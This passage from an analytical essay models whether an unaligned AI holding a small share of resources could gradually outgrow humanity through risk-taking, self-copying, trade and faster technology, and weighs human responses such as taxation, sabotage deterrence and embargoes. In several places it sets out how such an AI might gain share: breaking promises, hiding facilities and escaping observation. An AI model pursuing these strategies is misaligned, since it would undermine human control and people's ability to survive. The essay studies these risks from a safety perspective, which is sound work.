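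An AI that reinvests everything is more like the optimist whose spending doesn't change. This gives Carlsmith's suggestion some support, since a badly mistaken agent outgrows well-informed ones by happening to take the amount of risk that maximises growth. But the optimist doesn't take over in this model. As it gets richer, it bids up the price of the risky asset until the asset returns less than the safe one on average. If the optimist owned nearly everything, the remaining well-informed investors' wealth would grow 9 points faster than its own. This rise in price would protect them less from an AI that built things for itself and rarely traded with them.

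A rational agent can also ruin itself. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by the economists Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because they pay out so much that a long enough run of losses uses up what they have kept. This may be fine for owners who have already enjoyed the dividends. An unaligned AI that steadily turned its resources into paperclips might also accept eventual ruin, and the human side's share would then rise.

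### Double or nothing

Suppose a gamble doubles an agent's resources with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys them. After ten rounds, the agent's expected resources are 6.2 times what it started with, but it has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If 1,000 agents with equal resources each take this gamble independently for ten rounds, about six survive, each with 1,024 times its original resources, so the group as a whole has about six times what it started with.

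The effect on the human share depends on how many AIs gamble independently. Suppose the human side has 99 units and stays at that level, while the unaligned side gambles 1 unit for ten rounds. If a single AI holds that unit, humans have a 99.4% chance of ending up with everything and a 0.6% chance of ending up with 9%, for an average share of 99.4%. If 1,000 independent AIs divide the unit equally, the human share usually ends between 90% and 98%, with an average of about 94%. The unaligned side's expected resources are the same in both cases.

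A thousand AIs that make the same bet will win or lose together, as if they were one AI. This could easily happen if they were copies of one model with the same blind spots, or if they all depended on the same supplier. We therefore learn little from the number of unaligned AIs unless we also know how likely they are to fail together.

In a similar case from economics, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) proposed in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that investors who underestimate risk could come to dominate a market if their trades didn't affect prices. Most would lose share of wealth, but a few would become rich enough to raise the group's total share. Blume and Easley object that this works only if the number of such investors is assumed to be infinite before time passes, because in any group of fixed size the lucky few eventually fail too.

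The gamble above illustrates their point. After 20 rounds, a group of 1,000 has only about a 4% chance of any survivors. To average even one survivor, the group would need to start with about 165 members for 10 rounds, 27,000 for 20, or 750 million for 40.

But AIs might be able to replace the ones that fail. Suppose each survivor splits its resources equally between two copies after every round, and the copies gamble independently from then on. Let $e$ be the probability that all the descendants of one AI eventually fail. Either the AI fails at once, or it succeeds and both copies' descendants eventually fail, so

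$$e = 0.4 + 0.6e^2$$

The solution is $e = 2/3$, which means that a single AI has a one-in-three chance of starting a line that lasts forever. A group of 1,000 would almost certainly last, and its resources would grow by about 20% a round. After 40 rounds, the human side's 99 units would be about 6% of the total. Splitting thus spreads the risk of a gamble that would otherwise almost certainly be fatal, but only if the copies fail independently.

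Copying the AI's gamble would be a mistake for humans who care about survival. Suppose Christiano's 99 human groups and the AI all gamble independently for ten rounds without splitting. By symmetry, humans can still expect 99% of whatever is left, but there is a 55% chance that nothing is left. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because her players can't destroy any of the total. If only the AI gambled, the humans would almost certainly end up with everything, so they would do much better by declining.

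### Risks that endanger everyone

When an unaligned AI takes a gamble that could ruin only itself, the human side has some protection, because each failure raises the human share of resources. This protection disappears when a failure would destroy everyone. The unaligned side then gets all the extra growth if the gamble succeeds, even though the human side also bears the risk.

Suppose taking a risk raises a side's annual growth rate by 1 percentage point but has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying everything. The human side starts with 99% of resources. If both sides take the risk, their accidents are independent. The expected share in the table is the probability that the world survives multiplied by the human share if it does.

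| Who takes the risk | Period | Chance that the world survives | Human share if it does | Expected human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 or 460 years | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Unaligned AI only | 100 years | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| Both sides | 100 years | 82% | 99% | 81% |
| Unaligned AI only | 460 years | 63% | 50% | 32% |
| Both sides | 460 years | 40% | 99% | 39% |

Over a century, the human side does better by being careful. Over 460 years, its expected share is larger if it takes the same risks as the unaligned AI, but this comparison counts a guaranteed half of the resources as equal to a 50% chance of getting them all. People who cared more about surviving than about owning most of the universe would probably still decline those risks. Christiano's point about recklessness is strongest here, because taking the same risks would defeat much of the purpose of keeping the resources.

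Some people might take the risk anyway. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which players gain an advantage from an unsafe activity but threaten everyone's survival if they exceed some unknown threshold. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, even if some value winning more than others. The most reckless player alone determines whether a given level can be an equilibrium. In a contest like this, the cautious players would not lose share to the reckless one, because they would match its level of activity, but everyone would face greater danger.

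Polborn also finds that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further competitors make the players less reckless. In the double-or-nothing case, by contrast, having more gamblers makes it more likely that some reckless ones survive. The number of AIs may have a different effect if each can cause a catastrophe independently. If 100 AIs each had a 0.1% chance per year of destroying the world, the world would have a 37% chance of lasting ten years.

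A commenter under Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If triggering it took very few resources, even a very small agent could endanger the whole universe. People could then infer almost nothing about how dangerous an agent was from its share of resources, and they might have to prevent experiments that could trigger vacuum decay everywhere.

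An unaligned AI with something to lose might agree to avoid shared risks, but in the example above, being the only one to take them raises its expected share from 1% to 32% over 460 years. If it knew that humans would copy it, its expected share would be only 0.4%, and it would prefer that neither side took the risk. To deter it, humans would have to convince it that they would copy it, even though copying it would give them a 60% chance of losing everything.

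## How size, trade and copying change the race

The share formula treats each side's growth rate as fixed, but that rate may depend on how large the side is, whom it trades with and what it can copy. Premise 5 of the argument from unequal growth is that none of these effects restores the human side's share. One reason to doubt this premise is that the human side starts out 99 times larger than its rival, and in an economy run by AI, being larger might make a side grow faster.

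### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, which would be share drift between countries. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years. This growth has been roughly exponential, so economies that grow at the same rate have kept their relative sizes.

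This could change once AI and robots can do all the work and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Output can then pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output. Machines that build copies of themselves would give steady exponential growth. If a larger economy also improves its technology faster, because it has more AI doing research, growth speeds up over time. Davidson expects this, though he notes that most economists don't think AI will accelerate growth much. He illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

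$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is an economy's starting size, and $k$ measures how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation gives infinite output at $t = 1/(kY_0)$, which is impossible, so it can hold only until the economy nears physical limits.

Suppose each side's growth rate is $k$ times its size, with the same $k$ for both, and the human side has size 99 while unaligned AI has size 1. If the human side starts by growing at 3% a year, the AI starts at 0.03%. After 30 years the human side has grown tenfold, the AI has grown by less than 1%, and the human share has risen from 99% to 99.9%. The AI reaches runaway growth first only if its $k$ is more than 99 times larger. A 10% handicap for the human side would hardly matter here, whereas with fixed growth rates it would lower the human share to 86%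 by the time the AI had doubled 40 times.

Even a much weaker size effect than the one in Davidson's equation could protect a large human majority. Suppose the growth rate is $kY^a$. Setting $a = 1$ gives Davidson's equation, and $a = 0$ gives a growth rate that doesn't depend on size. The unaligned AI then gains share only if its $k$ is more than $(H_0/U_0)^a$ times the human side's, where $H_0$ and $U_0$ are the starting sizes of the human side and the unaligned AI. The table gives this threshold for two starting points.

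| Strength of the size effect, $a$ | AI starts with 1% of resources | AI starts with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 3 |
| 1 | 99 | 9 |

Nobody knows what $a$ would be. At $a = 0.1$, an economy ten times as large grows only about 26% faster, but an AI that starts with 1% of resources would still need a 58% advantage in $k$ to gain any share.

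Accelerating growth helps the human majority only if it acts as one economy, and is very dangerous if the majority is divided. Christiano divided humans into 99 groups as a reasoning device, but if the groups really were isolated, each would be the same size as the AI. Suppose the groups and the AI all follow Davidson's equation, but the AI's $k$ is 1% larger. By the time each human group has grown 100-fold, the AI has grown 9,900-fold, or about 13 doublings, and is as large as all 99 groups combined. At fixed growth rates, a 1% handicap over the same number of doublings would reduce the human side's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

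It also blurs the distinction between one-off and recurring losses. If one of the isolated groups lost 1% of its resources once, its smaller size would slow its later growth, and it would fall behind in much the same way as a group with a lower $k$. A united human side, however, could lose nine-tenths of its resources and still grow almost ten times as fast as the AI.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and staying together

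The first of four objections Davidson considers to his argument is that countries trade. If several countries trade extensively, their combined size determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold rise in American output relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 72%. Together with its allies, it already has slightly more than half.

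Without trade, an unaligned AI with 1% of resources would be in a very weak position, because the human economy would outgrow it. If it traded freely with humans and shared their technology, its growth would depend on the size of the combined economy. In Davidson's equation, the two growth rates would then be $k_H(H+U)$ and $k_U(H+U)$, so the human side's larger size would no longer help it grow faster than the AI. If $k_H$ is 10% below $k_U$, the human side completes 10% fewer doublings than the unaligned AI, just as it would with fixed rates. Trade could therefore bring back the drift that the size effect had prevented.

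Humans could in principle demand good terms for this access. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of the world economy could gain a majority through trade, since its alternative to a deal is to shrink toward irrelevance. He thinks a natural bargain would split the gains so that everyone's share stayed constant. But human companies would negotiate separately, and each would keep the profit from its own sales while the loss of share fell on everybody.

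The second objection Davidson considers is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson isn't convinced by this objection. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and its output would soon recover if it was doubling every year or faster. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually.

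A small unaligned AI would start at a serious disadvantage. The human side would already have the mines, chip factories and power stations, while the AI would have to build a complete industrial economy from 1% of the world's resources. Until it succeeded, it would depend on human suppliers. A growth advantage in software would be worth much less if the AI couldn't replace its own worn-out chips.

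The objection about precedent is that a majority might not stay together. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson finds two replies especially convincing: a shared ideology could hold the winning bloc together, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

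Humans could probably exclude an unaligned AI without making one another feel threatened, because "AI that nobody chose" is a fairly clear category. But they might still divide for ordinary political reasons. Suppose two rival human blocs have 49.5 units of resources each and don't trade with each other, while the AI has 1 unit. If only one bloc trades with the AI, that bloc belongs to the larger economy and grows faster. Both blocs would therefore have a reason to offer the AI generous terms, which would make its 1% worth far more than a 1% share normally is.

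### Whether an unaligned AI would trade

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why unequal partners trade. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 robots in a day, while a human company can make 1 chip or 5 robots. The AI is better at making both, but it gives up one chip for each robot it makes, while the company gives up only a fifth of a chip. If the AI buys robots from the company for half a chip each, both gain.

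This doesn't explain why the AI would pay for the company's factory when it could take it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI that can do far more with a person's resources than the person can has a strong motive to seize them, and that comparative advantage leads to trade only when guarantees already protect the weaker party. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who points out that Europeans didn't necessarily gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

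A stable standoff would provide much of the missing protection. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from humans or steal it. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft. Humans will punish theft if doing so leaves them better off than letting it go. Because the AI expects them to punish it, it trades. By the same reasoning, it will steal if each theft is too small to be worth punishing.

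Thompson also argues that an AI might restrain itself even when humans can't punish it. Humans could move to a rival AI, or a patient AI could take only part of what they produce so that they kept producing. An AI with no long-term interest in humans might pay in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. These incentives make complete predation less likely, but humans do progressively worse in each case, and none of them gives humans reason to expect a constant share.

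How much an AI would concede depends on how badly it needs humans. In a model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI that doesn't care about people could use all resources alone at a fraction $\theta$ of full productivity, or give humans a share $x$ and use the rest at full productivity. It gains from the deal only if

$$x < 1 - \theta$$

If the AI could produce 80% as much without people, it would give up at most 20% of resources to keep them working. If it could produce 99% as much, it would give up at most 1%. Threats raise this limit. If the AI could produce a fraction $\theta$ of its potential output without people, and a breakdown in bargaining would cost it a fraction $\gamma$, the limit becomes $1 - \theta + \gamma$. An AI that didn't need humans at all would still give up as much as 30% if they could destroy 30% of what it could produce.

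Mohseni assumes that $\theta$ rises and $\gamma$ falls as AI becomes more capable, which would leave humans with little bargaining power. He also assumes that if bargaining fails, the AI ends up with all resources, minus any damage from the conflict. The model therefore fits a late stage of the race better than the beginning, when humans own 99% of resources and the AI depends on their factories. An unaligned AI would probably trade at first, when access to the human economy would help it most, and could stop once it no longer needed humans.

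### How far copying could slow the drift

Davidson finds diffusion the strongest objection. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy the difficult discoveries that the leading country has to make. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. AI methods also spread easily. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it much easier to build similar systems, even though the company mainly showed a graph of how performance improved with more computing power.

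Davidson gives another reason to expect diffusion after AI automates research. Most of the world's factories and skilled manual workers would be outside the leading AI country, so AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might tell German workers how to make better robots with German machines. Those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. An unaligned AI that relied on human factories would likewise have trouble keeping its inventions to itself.

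Copying can turn a growing technological lead into a fixed one. Suppose unaligned AI improves its technology one percentage point a year faster than humans could on their own, and humans close a tenth of the gap each year by copying. The AI's lead grows until copying exactly offsets its faster progress, which happens when its technology is about 10% better. If growth comes only from better technology, the human share falls from 99% to about 98.9% and stays there. Without copying, the two sides would have equal shares after 460 years.

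Even a fixed technological lead can increase unaligned AI's share of resources when machines build more machines. If 10% better technology lets the unaligned AI's stock of machines grow at 33% a year while the human side's grows at 30%, the unaligned AI catches up after about 150 years. To stop losing share, the human side would have to quickly copy almost all of the AI's better technology.

Unaligned AI could also copy from humans. The human side would do most of the world's research at first, and people publish a lot of it. An AI could read the papers and take apart the products, so it would share in the technological benefits of a large economy without belonging to it. This weakens the protection that humans get from their size. That protection is strongest when the two economies are separate, but technology spreads most when they are closely connected, so someone who rejects premise 5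 can't count on the full benefit of both.

The unaligned AI might copy technology more easily than the human side could. Humans might not understand its designs, or might be unwilling to use them without long tests for hidden flaws. They could copy a better battery fairly safely, but a copy of the unaligned AI wouldn't serve them. Some of the AI's advantages also aren't technological. It might grow faster because it consumes nothing and breaks promises whenever that helps it, and humans already know how to do both but have decided not to.

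### Whether a lead of months could be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that copying may be too slow to matter. In his scenario, progress is 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, but leaks and spying speed up only a little because they still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

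A three-year lead in such a world would be worth 30 to 300 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in history, 30 years of technological progress would have let one country defeat the whole world of 30 years earlier. By this measure, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as before. His evidence is also mostly about warships, aircraft and conquest, and a stable standoff is supposed to rule out conquest. It gives more support to the idea that technology can advance too fast for rivals to copy than to any particular effect on economic shares.

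Kokotajlo also gives a toy model in which a leading project falls further ahead even though everyone else combined makes more discoveries. Each project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 10 secret discoveries a year, its closest rival makes 9, and everyone else publishes 100. After ten years the leader can use 1,100 discoveries and the rival 1,090. The leader's advantage has grown from 1 discovery to 10, but that is still less than 1% of the total, so secrecy alone gives the leader only a small advantage here. He notes that the lead would widen much faster if each discovery also made later ones easier.

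Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo answers that whole economies leak secrets much more easily than AI projects do. An unaligned AI might leak even less, since it would have no employees for a rival to bribe or hire.

In reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo wrote that a head start of years would definitely let even a small nation outgrow the rest of the world, and that a head start of months might, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining followers without comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining followers whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson's assumption fits a standoff in which human-serving AI is about as capable as unaligned AI. Kokotajlo's fits better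 if the human side's AI is months behind during a period of very fast progress.

Even a large technological lead takes time to become a lead in factories and power stations. Davidson estimates that to outgrow the world, a single company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more productive physical capital than everyone else combined, or about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

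Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could match human workers. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that by the time the company's lead mattered, its AI would be well beyond human level, which made faster doubling more plausible. He still considers this outcome unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. An unaligned AI would need the same number of doublings from the same starting point, and people would have even more reason to stop it. It could succeed with slower growth only if its advantage lasted longer than nine months.

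### RAND's simulations of lasting leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models these forces more formally to study when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their technology ($\Delta x$), how widely they have put AI to work, which Sytsma calls deployment ($\Delta z$), and their hardware for running AI ($\Delta h$). All three are logarithmic, so a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead.

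When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, the first two gaps change as follows:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\Delta z \qquad\qquad \frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z$$

A negative $\lambda_x$ means that the follower closes the technology gap by copying and catching up. At $-0.14$, half of the gap would disappear in about five years. Similarly, $\lambda_z$ describes how fast the deployment gap closes. The other two parameters connect the gaps: $\beta$ measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and $\rho$ how much better AI leads to wider use. If technology doesn't feed on itself, so that $\lambda_x$ is negative, the lead grows when

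$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year by themselves, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the logarithmic gap grows by about 10% a year. A leader that starts with 10% more income than the follower then has about twice the follower's income after 20 years and about 180 times after 40. Because the gap would grow slowly at first, it would be hard to tell in time which case applied.

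Scarce hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, but the follower may still not catch up, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the effect of income on hardware investment and $\lambda_h$ describes how fast the hardware gap closes by itself. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda_x = -0.1$ and $\lambda_h = -0.2$, the lead shrinks if $\mu$ is 0.01 and grows if it is 0.1.

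A positive $\lambda_x$ means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI enough to outweigh copying. In the model, the lead then grows whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\rho$.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model's forces made the blocs converge and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

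| Head start | Convergence, fast investment | Convergence, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold by year 20, and the income ratio averaged only 1.3. A longer head start made very large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged, because convergence depends on the feedback between them, not on the size of the initial lead.

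Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between deployment and technology drove the other 2. According to a shorter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely the outcomes are. The model draws $\lambda_x$ evenly from $-0.3$ to $0.5$, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs have self-reinforcing technology by assumption. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the table shows.

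Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.5 on estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, but had to assume how much of the benefit the leader would keep. $\beta$ and $\rho$ range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. Sytsma also assumes that copying closes the same fraction of a gap whatever its size, and notes that if followers copied faster when they were further behind, some of the unlimited leads would become large but finite.

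Sytsma then tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20 and, where the gap still occurred, the average delay.

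| Policy and strength | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Delay | Prevented, other cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
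| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial worked well only when technology wasn't self-reinforcing, and those results rest on about 82 runs. Acting earlier helped. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began soon enough. A gap counted as prevented if it stayed below a hundredfold for 20 years, so some leads could have reached that size later. This matters for share drift because the contest may last much longer than 20 years.

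Applying any of this to unaligned AI is an inference, because Sytsma assumes that each bloc's AI reliably does what its operators want. The model also has no explicit trade between the blocs, and it measures income per person, so it leaves out the size effect that would favour a large human side. An unaligned AI has no population to divide its income by. The human side could be either bloc, and if it led in technology and deployment, the same feedback would increase its share.

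If the unaligned AI led, a human side that waited as long as Sytsma's follower would act much too late. The human side starts with 99% of resources, but its share would have fallen to 17% by the time the AI had five times as much.

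## Whether the slower side can hold its share without attacking

The human side would have its best chance of slowing the unaligned AI at the start, when humans still hold 99% of resources. Christiano doesn't think a majority has to copy a productive minority. The 99 human groups in his example could act together to tax the unaligned AI or shut it down, and they might then get more than their proportional share.

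### Taxing or stopping a minority

A modest tax would be enough to stop share drift. Suppose the unaligned side would otherwise grow faster by a gap $g$, and the human side takes a fraction $\tau$ of its rival's wealth each year and reinvests it. If $s$ is the human share, the shares stay constant when

$$\tau = gs$$

With a growth gap of 1 percentage point and a human share of 99%, the tax needed to hold that share is 0.99% of the AI's wealth a year. If the AI earns 10% on its wealth, the tax takes about a tenth of its income. Many companies pay a larger fraction of their profits to governments.

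In a stable standoff, however, the AI can refuse to pay. The human side would then have to seize its property, which the AI's threat of retaliation is meant to prevent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon observes that the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but hasn't been able to make it stop developing them. An unaligned AI with 1% of resources and a reliable way to retaliate would be in a position similar to North Korea's.

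Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. In a dispute over a tax, both sides have the same share of resources at stake, because whatever one gains the other loses. But an AI that valued its second factory as much as its first would accept larger gambles than people, who care a great deal about survival, so it might outbid them.

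Taxation is much easier if the AI depends on human institutions. A government can tax an AI that rents data centres and keeps its money in banks without threatening war. The AI could avoid the tax by building its own industrial base, but it would have to survive long enough to do so. Christiano's reply therefore seems right for the period before the AI has both an independent economy and a deterrent. Premise 1 of the argument from unequal growth assumes this period is over, or at least that the AI already has the deterrent.

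### Threatening retaliation against growth

If the human side can't tax its rival, it could threaten to attack if the rival grows too much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a related idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its AI projects. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

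A state might start by covertly sabotaging a rival's AI project, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, the main example of an activity worth deterring is fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation.

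MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They expect MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years while states set up a more stable system with inspections. They are writing about states, so applying MAIM to a standoff with unaligned AI extends their idea.

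A threat to attack is least believable when the rival gains share gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, warns about "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps too small to justify a response. A gradual shift in shares would consist entirely of such steps, and no single step would be worth a war.

The human side could announce that it would fight if its share fell below 90%. But on the day its share slipped from 90.0% to 89.9%, war would be about as unattractive as the day before. An AI that understood this might keep growing. The human side would need to make it hard for itself to back down, such as by handing the decision to a machine it couldn't switch off. That would be extremely dangerous if the machine made a mistake.

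Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs precise limits. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though "sufficiently" is undefined. They add that laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still affect behaviour. Both examples are good evidence that a threat can work without a precise threshold. But an attack on a power grid is a single event with an obvious victim, whereas building another factory harms no one directly.

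The threatened punishment also has to leave the AI worse off than if it had restrained itself. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state gains little by halting its own AI programme to avoid losing it to sabotage, because it ends up without the programme either way. Similarly, if the human side destroys only the factories above some limit, the AI risks only the resources it spent building them. To deter it, the human side would have to threaten to destroy more than the excess, which makes a larger war more likely.

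MIRI argues that sabotage would usually delay AI development without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and spread their hardware across many sites. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither.

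This is a serious problem if the goal is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, but less serious if the goal is only to keep shares constant. Suppose the unaligned side's resources double every year and the human side completes 10% fewer doublings. Sabotage that delayed the AI's growth by about five weeks each year would be enough to remove its advantage.

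The AI could sabotage the human side in return, and the effect on their shares would depend on how the damage scaled. If each side destroyed 0.05 units of the other's resources a year, the AI would lose 5% of its initial holdings and the human side only about 0.05%. If each side slowed the other's growth by the same number of weeks, the human side would remain behind by almost the same proportion. The AI might also be harder to hit, because it could hide its facilities while the human side's mines and power stations stood in the open. The human side could therefore benefit from limited sabotage only if it could find enough of the AI's resources and keep retaliation limited.

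Faster-growing AI projects could be hard to find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than American ones. With poor information, a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Slow growth leaves more time to investigate, but the small annual differences in growth that gradually shift each side's share are harder to measure than a breakthrough.

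The AI would have to believe the threat too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks a central danger is that states really would attack but their rivals don't expect them to. He notes that several countries, including North Korea, correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop them from building nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

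Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage could help even if it failed to deter. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. This would narrow the growth gap if protection took a larger fraction of the rival's resources than of the human side's. But in a mutual standoff the human side would have to protect its projects too.

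The threat of sabotage might also slow both sides enough to make a growth gap matter less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states keep their AI weak because they fear sabotage, even without an agreement. Such a freeze could protect most of the human share, because a small growth gap does little damage over only a few doublings. It is doubtful that the freeze could last, since *Against racing to AGI* expects better hardware and algorithms to make any such regime temporary.

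Others would rather avoid such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient, so that a state can avoid war without slowing its own technological progress. These measures could make a standoff more stable, but they don't ensure that a country keeps up with a faster-growing rival.

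### Withholding trade and technology

An embargo is less provocative than sabotage because it takes nothing the rival already owns. The human side could stop selling the rival AI chips, energy and machine parts, and keep its research secret. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling AI chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years.

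An embargo hurts both economies, but it usually hurts the smaller one more because that one depends more on trade. Suppose the human side grows at 10% a year with trade and 9.9% without it, while the AI grows at 11% with trade and 9% without it. After a century without trade, the human side would be about 10% poorer than with trade, but it would have 99.6% of all resources instead of 97%.

If the human side mainly cared about its final share, the embargo would be worthwhile. If it cared more about how well people lived over that century, it might prefer to trade. Individual companies and rival human blocs would also be tempted to break the embargo, because each would gain from its own trade with the AI.

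An embargo would be more effective early, because an AI that already made its own chips and robots would lose little from it. In Sytsma's simulations, restrictions on a leader's hardware worked better when followers imposed them early. But an early embargo is also more dangerous, because an AI that couldn't survive without imports might decide to fight while it still could.

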